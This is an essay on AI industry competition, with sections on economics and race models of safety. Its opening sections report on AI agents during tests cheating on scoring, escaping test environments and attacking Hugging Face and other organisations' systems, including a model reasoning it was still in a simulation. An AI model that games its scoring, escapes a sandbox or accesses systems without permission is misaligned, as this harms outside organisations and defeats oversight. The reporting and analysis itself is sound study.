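OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames the incident on the models' training and the company's own precautions. In training, agents had sometimes earned high scores by cheating, which taught them to cheat more. They also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could already fake the answers. According to the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked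 so they could make the fakes look genuine. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for faked answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had tools that scan agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. The people who handled the July alert also did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

OpenAI does not name competition as a cause in its account, and METR and Redwood Research could not determine whether it was one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decisions to carry on in May and June. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that the company had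 restricted independent auditing. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI would not say how many times its models had reached the internet without permission.

The best evidence of haste comes from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, two employees told executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw messages from the exchange.

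The exchange leaves two gaps. First, a release date may reflect pressure from a rival, investors, customers or a manager's ambition. Second, the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so its tests may not have been the ones executives wanted to hurry, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part. Joshua Saxe, who works for an AI security firm, told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He was giving an outsider's informed impression rather than a finding about these decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, though he said other companies were not much better. If he is right, competition can't be the whole cause, since OpenAI's rivals face it too.

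More time would very likely have prevented the harm. If OpenAI had halted the tests after any of the three warnings and found out what the agents were doing, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face when they did. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate is somewhat generous because the company had used lessons from the attack to improve the monitoring.

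A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries that may yet explain why OpenAI carried on. The investigators can demand documents that OpenAI chose not to publish.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because Irregular, a contractor that helped to run the tests, had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. According to Representative Casar's office, in one case the model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings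 were real, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta blamed Irregular for a similar error in a test of one of Meta's models. Irregular said it had resolved the problems. DT Next reported that Google has also disclosed that its AI escaped a test and attacked outside systems, but that alone isn't evidence of haste. An open connection isn't either, because a contractor can leave one behind in a slow test as easily as in a fast one. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every test, which would have taken far less time than the months critics want companies to spend.

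Anthropic did admit to one kind of haste. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". A badly designed environment can reward a model for cheating. In April Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some flawed environments still got through, and Anthropic suspects they contributed to the incidents.

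The company tested this idea by training a model on 80 environments that it knew to be flawed. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that careless training can cause such behaviour, but it does not prove that careless training caused the three real cases, because the experiment exposed the model to flawed environments far more than normal training would. In a later analysis, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and said that it had seen no sign of a problem this severe in its checks before release.

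In its August post, Anthropic urges the industry to guard against a race to the bottom, but it does not attribute its own incidents to one. The company never explained why it was producing environments so quickly. Competition is an obvious possible cause, because better training makes better products, but a company with no rivals might also want its models to improve fast.

### Harms that have happened and harms that people forecast

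The confirmed damage from the agent incidents is small compared with what executives fear. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, would soon be as capable.

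Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* described the attack more calmly, as a failure of safeguards in a research setting and not a sign that AI was about to take over. OpenAI's figures give this view some support. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often.

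But companies test their newest models internally before they add those protections, so protections on the public version don't contain a model under test. The attack shows that a group of agents can do things nobody asked for and that a leading company can miss it for days. Amodei's timing and damage figure are less certain. He presents them as a worry, not a calculation, and they depend on how quickly AI improves and whether companies fix the faults they have found.

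### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing to people. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack. They object to calling the agents "rogue", because people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules and resumed the tests after the alerts. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence. They would treat the attack as an ordinary failure of safeguards, for which the law can hold a company responsible.

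People who worry about catastrophe reply that the model's behaviour matters too. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and if a company punished the managers but trained its next model the same way, that model would still be dangerous. Amodei also argues that the small losses in July are a poor guide to future harm, because the same faults in a more capable system could do far more damage.

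The two sides disagree more about where investigators should start than about the facts. A company can be responsible for a test it ran carelessly even if it never intended the result. Monitoring the agents and stopping at the first alert would have protected Hugging Face in July and would also reduce the danger Amodei describes.

The critics have a better case with GPT-4o. By April 2025 OpenAI had formal tests for whether a frontier model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those tests could stop a launch. It had no such test for whether a chatbot agreed with everything a distressed person said. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the severe risks it tracked. This doesn't prove that work on catastrophic risks took resources away from protecting users' mental health, since OpenAI had enough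 money to pay for both. But money can't easily make up for a lack of time. When a company allows only a few days for testing, tests for one kind of harm leave less time for tests for the other.

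## What does the competition cost the economy and society, and what does it give?

The AI race would have large effects even if every product were safe. It has set off a building boom, and it affects what people earn, what they pay for software and what researchers study. AI would cause some of these effects without a race. It would still replace some workers if only one company sold it, but that company would have less reason to hurry or cut its prices.

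### Why firms may overspend

Day and Bang (2026) reported in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* that, as of February 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, an estimated 60% more than in 2025. That puts the 2025 total at roughly $400 billion. By comparison, analysts expected 21 other large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, to invest a combined $180 billion in 2026.

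The four companies have since raised those plans. They invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on the Turkish site hisse.net. That was almost all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses brought in over those nine months.

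Such spending can make sense for each firm even if much of it turns out to be wasted. Suppose two cloud companies are each considering an extra $100 billion of data centres, and each sees a one-in-three chance that demand for AI will be strong. If demand is strong and only one of them has built, it takes customers worth $400 billion in profit from the other. Whatever its rival does, a company that builds can therefore expect to gain, or avoid losing, about $133 billion on average, which is more than the $100 billion cost. Both companies build, so neither takes customers from the other, and each has spent $100 billion without gaining on its rival.

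The example leaves out the customers. Extra capacity lets more people use AI and pushes prices down, so money the companies waste may still benefit others.

Some evidence suggests that the companies think this way. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Bloomberg that all four expect one or two winners to take most of the market and that "none of them is willing to lose". 劉 wrote in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (2026) that the companies consider investing too little far more dangerous than investing too much. According to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted when the company raised its budget in April that it had no "very precise plan" for developing each AI product.

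The best evidence against overspending is customers' demand for cloud services. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion. A monopoly would also have built data centres to meet such demand, but it could have waited until more of the orders had arrived.

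### The danger of an AI-driven market fall

The building boom supports economic growth while it lasts. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that AI investment had helped offset the damage from war in the Middle East. But it saw "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies expect, or bring smaller economic gains, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If investors came to agree, share prices would fall and companies would cut their spending. People who own no AI shares could then lose their jobs.

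The IMF was less worried a year earlier. Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, argued that shareholders' money was funding most of the boom, so a fall in share prices need not spread to the rest of the financial system. The companies have since borrowed heavily. The largest data-centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (loans to borrowers with good credit ratings), up from less than 1% in 2024.

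Investors have also borrowed more. Realtid's *IMF* describes how Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had made concentrated bets on AI with borrowed money, had to sell in July after the bets lost value and its lenders demanded more collateral. Forced sales like these can turn a modest fall in prices into a steep one.

In July the Bank of England calculated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies' borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to borrow. In September the Bank warned that AI valuations could see a "sharper correction" than in July, though it noted that the July correction had caused "no spillover to core markets",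 according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

The latest warning came from the Bank of England on 26 November, after major share indexes had fallen 4% to 6% in three months. The Bank described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. It added that the effects on other markets had been limited so far (The Business Times, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a 6% fall shows little about how the financial system would cope with a 40% fall.

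Competition probably increases the danger of a bubble, though a monopoly could produce one too, because investors can overestimate any new technology. A company without rivals could expand slowly and pay for it from its income, while competing companies build before they know how much customers will buy, and borrow when they run short of cash.

### Why cloud owners can profit whichever developer wins

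The Bank of England used the word "circular" because some of the money returns to the companies that invested it. As the AI Now Institute described in 2025, a cloud company invests in an AI developer or gives it cheap computing power, and the developer commits to buying computing from that company, which counts the payments as revenue. If the developer does well, the cloud company also gains from its stake in the developer or takes a cut of the developer's sales. AI Now reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and that OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for its services.

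The IMF examined 14 of these deals announced since 2023. Investors, mostly the big cloud companies, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, and the deals involved another $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders, according to Realtid. If a developer fails, its backer can lose its investment and a major customer at the same time.

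AI Now argued that the companies that own cloud computing infrastructure benefit whichever AI developer comes out ahead. Every chatbot answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. If computing power stays scarce, these companies control the supply. If models become more efficient, their costs fall, and people may use AI so much more that total demand for computing power rises. They can also sell AI through their search engines, office software and advertising businesses.

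In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had taken far less computing power to train. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, while Amazon's and Meta's rose. Investors apparently expected cheaper AI to help companies that could use it in their products.

Google owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power, as Financial Express noted in *Why Google shares plunged over 10%*. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

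Large technology companies have some protection if one AI developer beats another, but little if demand for AI as a whole disappoints, so AI Now went too far when it wrote that "the house always wins". In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more cash than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua. Google has conceded that its AI answers and chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, so AI may be weakening its most profitable business. Google has disclosed more than $1 trillion in future commitments, including leases, equipment and energy, which could be hard to escape if demand fell.

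AI Now also underestimated demand. It saw little market for AI and thought OpenAI was unlikely to make money from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI hasn't yet shown that it can make a profit, but its reported sales are now tens of billions of dollars a year.

Frontier AI needs so much computing power that a few large companies would probably dominate the supply under any market structure. The race makes developers more dependent on these suppliers, because a developer that stopped to build its own data centres would fall behind. But competition among the suppliers gives developers more bargaining power. Anthropic can buy from Google, Amazon or SpaceX, so it has more than OpenAI had when it relied on Microsoft alone.

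### Why firms may automate too much

Competition can also affect jobs in industries that develop no AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled an industry in which each firm decides how many workers to replace with AI. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales, but most of the lost sales would have gone to the firm's competitors.

Their illustrative figures can be scaled to a task that costs $100 in wages. AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker who loses the job recovers 30% of the lost income from new work or benefits, which leaves her $70 poorer. She used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that replaced her loses only $3.50, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

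Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the model also includes a cost that rises as a firm automates more of its work. Write *s* for the saving per task, *ℓ* for the industry's lost sales per task, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how steeply the extra cost rises. Each firm earns most by automating this share of its tasks:

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

The firms' combined profit is highest when they all automate a smaller share:

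(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

The table applies the model's formulas to the figures above, with *k* set at $100. The changes are relative to an industry with no automation.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | −24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | −36.8% |
| 10 | 66.5% | +$1.16 | −46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | −49% |

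With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximize its profits. Lost sales and the cost of installing AI cancel out the savings, so the firms gain nothing while their workers lose almost half their income. A monopoly stops automating at 35% because it bears the full loss of sales itself.

Firms cannot avoid this outcome even if they foresee it, because each earns more by automating at the higher rate whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to hold back would not last for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose, which would be $31.50 in the example with ten firms. They argue that a universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs but leave each firm's reason to automate unchanged.

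The authors believe the real problem is probably worse than their model shows, partly because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But their calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because it counts the industry's lower revenue but not the gain to buyers who pay less. The basic model keeps the industry's output fixed, so when displaced workers spend less, prices fall and other buyers get the same goods for less money. The basic model also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When the authors relaxed that assumption, the excess automation shrank, but it did not disappear under conditions they considered realistic.

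In this model, the competing firms are those that buy AI, not those that develop it. Even if a single company supplied all AI, it could sell to ten rival insurers, and each would have the same reason to replace staff. Competition among developers matters indirectly, because it makes AI cheaper and better, and so makes more jobs worth automating.

### Are workers already losing jobs to AI?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that job losses have not yet reached the scale at which their model would matter. If an industry laid off many workers and its profits then fell, that would be a clear sign that losses had reached that scale, since cost-cutting normally raises profits.

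Companies' own announcements are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The payments company Block cut almost half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. That may be true, but it is also a more flattering explanation than overhiring. AI can also lead to job cuts because companies need to pay for data centres. Microsoft, whose AI spending has soared, offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 workers to trim its budget, according to Finance.ua.

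Payroll records offer better evidence. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, does not claim that AI had caused mass unemployment. Young workers could plausibly be affected first, since AI is often good at the routine tasks companies give beginners.

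Remote work is a rival explanation. Programming and many other jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, where beginners have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues, so employers may have decided that training them was no longer worthwhile. An earlier version of the Stanford study found a similar pattern after excluding jobs suited to remote work, which suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation. But the two causes could reinforce each other, because a manager who finds it hard to train a beginner remotely has more reason to try AI instead.

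Even if AI caused the entire gap, the finding does not show that competition made firms automate too much, because a monopoly would also hire fewer beginners if software did their work more cheaply.

### Who decides what AI researchers study?

The race also gives companies more influence over research. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They were less dominant at leading conferences, where 38% of papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry. Universities still produced a lot of research but could rarely build the largest models.

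Large technology firms spend far more on AI than governments do. American government agencies outside defence spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, according to the same study. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported a loss of $7.66 billion on activities that it does not assign to any one business, which it said mainly reflected AI research and development.

A company can shape research without censoring anyone, by choosing which questions to fund. At a conference in 2021, Gebru cited *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of AI research with tobacco companies' funding of research on smoking. The comparison is a useful warning about conflicts of interest, but it describes the research itself less well, because tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a known danger, while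 much AI research produces tools that people want.

Universities also have bad incentives. Brown reported in *Ex-Google researcher* Gebru's complaint that they do not reward long-term research. Gebru hoped to see AI for specific tasks and groups of people instead of general systems that mostly reflect the views of dominant groups.

Most of the shift to industry came before ChatGPT, so the current race did not start it. Large models need expensive computers, which industry would own even if one company had a monopoly. But competition affects which projects get the computers. A company losing users to a rival has more reason to move researchers from a question that might matter in ten years to one that will improve the next release. This strengthens the argument in Gebru's 2021 paper that large models crowd out other useful work.

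### How much electricity does it take?

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected this to more than double by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, not just those used for AI.

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can still strain the places where companies build them. As Day and Bang reported, the rush to build has squeezed energy supplies, made other users worry about higher prices, and brought developers into conflict with communities over power and water. The companies pay for their own electricity, but their neighbours' bills may rise, and any extra carbon emissions harm everyone.

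The IMF warned in October that energy shortages might also weaken AI's contribution to growth, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026).

AI would need a great deal of electricity even if one company served all its users with the same technology. Competition adds some waste, because several companies train similar models when one might be enough. It also rewards companies that get power soonest, and the fastest source may not be the cleanest. But electricity is a large cost, so competitors have a strong reason to make their models more efficient. Greater efficiency may not reduce total electricity use, however. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible.

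### Cheaper AI for more people

The clearest benefit of competition is lower prices. Better technology probably explains part of the recent fall, but a monopoly would have less reason to pass the savings on to customers than a company that has to match close rivals' prices or offer something better.

Some of today's low prices may not last if investors are covering the companies' losses. This subsidy appears to be small at Anthropic, whose operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of its revenue. Slightly higher prices would have covered its costs if it had kept its customers. Companies that give most of their users free access may depend on investors much more.

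Competition has also given more people access to AI. Google kept its chatbot Meena from the public and opened Bard only after ChatGPT appeared. This is the best evidence that competition made the technology available sooner, though it is also evidence of haste. Google now puts AI into products that billions of people use. AI Now calls these people "captive users" who give Google an unfair advantage over smaller companies. They can still benefit while Google gains market power, as when a student gets a free tutor.

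### More activity or more output?

AI can make workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more customer problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. This is good evidence of a real gain, because customers want their problems solved.

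Claims about programming often rest on weaker measures. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that the coding agent Devin lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. Even if one engineer can write as much code as five, somebody still has to check it, combine it with the rest of the product and fix what breaks. A company could write five times as much code and release only slightly more software, or release much more software that few people use. Productivity studies should therefore measure finished products and how much people use them, as well as lines of code.

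Gains in one call centre may also be a poor guide to the whole economy. The Bank of England thinks AI could raise productivity in many industries but is uncertain how large the gains will be or when they will come. Growth figures are not yet a reliable measure of these gains, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it.

AI would bring many of the same productivity gains under any market structure, since a monopoly could sell a call centre the same assistant. Competition mostly affects how soon these gains arrive and who keeps them. A monopoly could charge the call centre almost as much as the assistant saved it, while rival developers have to charge less, so the call centre keeps more of the saving. If the call centre has rivals too, some of the saving should reach its customers.

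## Would fewer competitors make AI safer?

Customers usually gain when more companies compete to sell AI, but more competition may not make the public safer. Some economists argue that each extra rival narrows the leader's advantage and makes it harder for every company to be cautious. Critics of the big technology firms reply that a few dominant companies are dangerous because nobody can check their work or refuse their terms.

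The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that the number of developers whose models offer the best mix of quality and price has risen from two to eight in three years. A developer usually stays among them for only a few months.

### How more rivals could raise the risk

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more firms meant smaller leads and so less safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Any company would hurry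 to get the benefits sooner, but one with rivals also hurries to beat them.

When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing to build AGI even if the winner would lose on average. Suppose that an AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. A safe one is worth 10 to the company that builds it first, while an unsafe one causes a disaster in which every company loses 20, including those that never joined the race. On average, the winner loses 5. But if others are going to build AGI anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 10, while a company with a one-in-three chance of winning expects to lose about 8.3. It therefore joins, although all the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI.

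Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris (2026), his university's policy school, that pressure to keep up with competitors may be why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds everyone would relieve that pressure. Executives may also want good publicity or to burden smaller rivals.

The model also complicates proposals to limit companies' computing power. Below the critical number of competitors, giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because some of the extra goes to safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

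Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to hurry. The model runs from when AI can automate AI programming to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5, but does not guarantee the prize.

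Gan then calculated how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. He measured danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. The table compares racing companies with three companies that follow a common rule, which sets research spending at the level best for the group.

| Companies | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
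|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

For three racing companies, the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%. Impatience for profits adds 0.25 points. The other 0.5 points come from an externality, since each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

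The contest looks less dominant when Gan measures its effect on risk. Removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, while keeping it but making each company count all the danger it creates lowers the risk to 33%. The contest explains 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan could remove the contest and the companies' failure to count all the danger. When the starting risk is 25%, the contest explains 44%.

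None of these figures is a measurement of the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. He also assumed that each added company brings its own computing power. The table therefore describes a newcomer's arrival better than a merger, which would pool two companies' computers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the total fixed, which makes their model a better guide to mergers.

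### Why two rivals might be the worst number

A year earlier, one of those economists had reached a different answer in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the loosest developer's choice determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Polborn found that one developer would be safer than several, but that developers would take the most risk when there were two. With ten rivals, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is unlikely to change who wins, so it has less reason to take the risk.

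This depends on how much the companies want to win. Write *N* for the number of developers and *w* for the value of winning, measured against a catastrophe that costs each developer 1. In Polborn's model, the incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*)).

If winning is worth half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, this falls from 0.10 with two developers to 0.04 with ten. If winning is worth three times as much, it rises from 0.30 with two to 0.33 with three before it starts to fall. Two developers is the worst number only when winning is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe. That is plausible if a catastrophe means human extinction, but less so if it means the company goes bankrupt.

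Gan found a similar pattern when he assumed that each company adds a fixed amount of danger. In his calculations, each company had less reason to hurry as the number of companies grew beyond three, but the total risk still rose because more companies could cause a disaster.

In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level of risk, because the others loosen their restrictions to keep up. Removing a cautious company would therefore not improve safety, and a newcomer could increase the risk if it wanted to win more than any existing developer.

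Two rivals may even delay releasing their AI for longer than is in their own interest. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release their AI immediately or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gains a larger market share, but its release also shows the rival whether similar technology is safe. A large advantage from going first can make both companies release too early. When private tests are unreliable and the two systems are very similar, each may instead wait for the other to take the risk.

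This second outcome is too slow only when judged by the two companies' joint profit, and the public may welcome the delay. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their model applies better to a faulty chatbot than to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### The danger of a dominant company

A single company in Gan's model would be as cautious as three companies under the common rule, because it would have nobody to beat and a catastrophe would destroy everything it owned. But it would have no such reason to prevent harm that left its business intact. A company whose chatbot harms a small number of vulnerable users may lose little, especially if other users have nowhere else to go.

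A dominant company would also make decisions that affect everyone. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) grants that many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He compares AI with democracy and open science, which both rely on many people taking part. The AI Now Institute describes AI as a fight over power and accuses the industry of controlling information and access to infrastructure. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that the largest firms are using their control of computing power, data and distribution to dominate the products that others build with AI.

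These arguments are about accountability, which the race models leave out. In the models, a company's caution depends on its own gains and losses, not on whether a regulator, journalist or employee can find out what it is doing. The Gebru case shows why this omission matters. Google controlled research into its own product, and its critics could work elsewhere partly because other companies employed AI researchers.

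Relying on very few AI systems is also a safety risk. As Choi and colleagues point out, if banks and hospitals use the same model, one fault could disrupt them all at once. Having several suppliers would give some protection, though less if their models were trained in similar ways and shared the same faults.

Breaking up large companies could also have drawbacks. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that some market power may encourage innovation, because companies invest more when they expect to profit. The same could be true of safety research, although a company that can afford it still needs a reason to do it.

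### Competition among companies that use AI

Most buyers of AI use it in their own products, and competition among these buyers can favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several rival businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to train the model further, and it can also pay the supplier to make the model safer.

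A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can win customers from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that if five agencies sell moderately similar trips, a small cut in the cost of mistakes is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes the cut as to the whole industry. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they were trying to maximise their combined profits.

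The supplier may spend too little on safety. This work helps every agency, but the supplier negotiates its fee with each one separately and receives only part of what the work is worth to them. All the agencies could gain by paying it more, but none has a reason to pay for improvements that its rivals would also get.

More agencies do not always make the model safer. Each new agency reduces the others' profits and safety spending, but it also gives the supplier another customer for its safety work. Total safety spending falls as the first few agencies join, then rises once there are so many that the supplier does most of the safety work.

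Tsoy's main model shows that competition promotes safety when the business that sells the product bears the losses from the product's mistakes. If the chatbot instead helped a criminal attack a stranger, the agency would lose much less. Tsoy considered everyday errors and explicitly left out catastrophes. The model has a single supplier, so it cannot show whether there should be fewer frontier companies.

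### Can a race to the top offset the race to the bottom?

Amodei expects good practice to spread in other ways besides competition for recruits. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety research, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Sometimes, he says, customers and the media also make rivals take an interest in a practice. His idea is different from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, which would still be a race.

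Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Amodei also says that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. Mowshowitz took this as a reason not to lead, especially since he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

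Some of Gan's results support the objection. He found that if safety research became 25% more productive and the three companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer technology makes speed less dangerous, so the companies would speed up. Copying good practice would still help, but the risk would fall only to 66%.

Setting an example of restraint also has a limited effect. If one of Gan's three companies adopted the pace set by the common rule, the others would cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, but that reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

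The evidence that staff prefer to work for safer companies is thin, and comes mostly from Amodei's account of what his recruits tell the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Even a false impression, though, could lead those companies to adopt good practices.

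At least one large buyer has penalised an AI company for limiting how its model could be used. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, an undated online compilation, the American defence department blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to let the military use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared those limits, and 70 of them signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". OpenAI then made a deal with the department that week, on terms the department had reportedly refused to offer Anthropic.

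If that account is right, the department accepted some limits but could turn to another supplier when it disliked Anthropic's. Competition therefore weakened one company's power to decide how the military uses AI. By Konwinski's argument, this could be good, because private companies should not make such decisions alone. People who think Anthropic's limits protected the public will see it as a race to the bottom.

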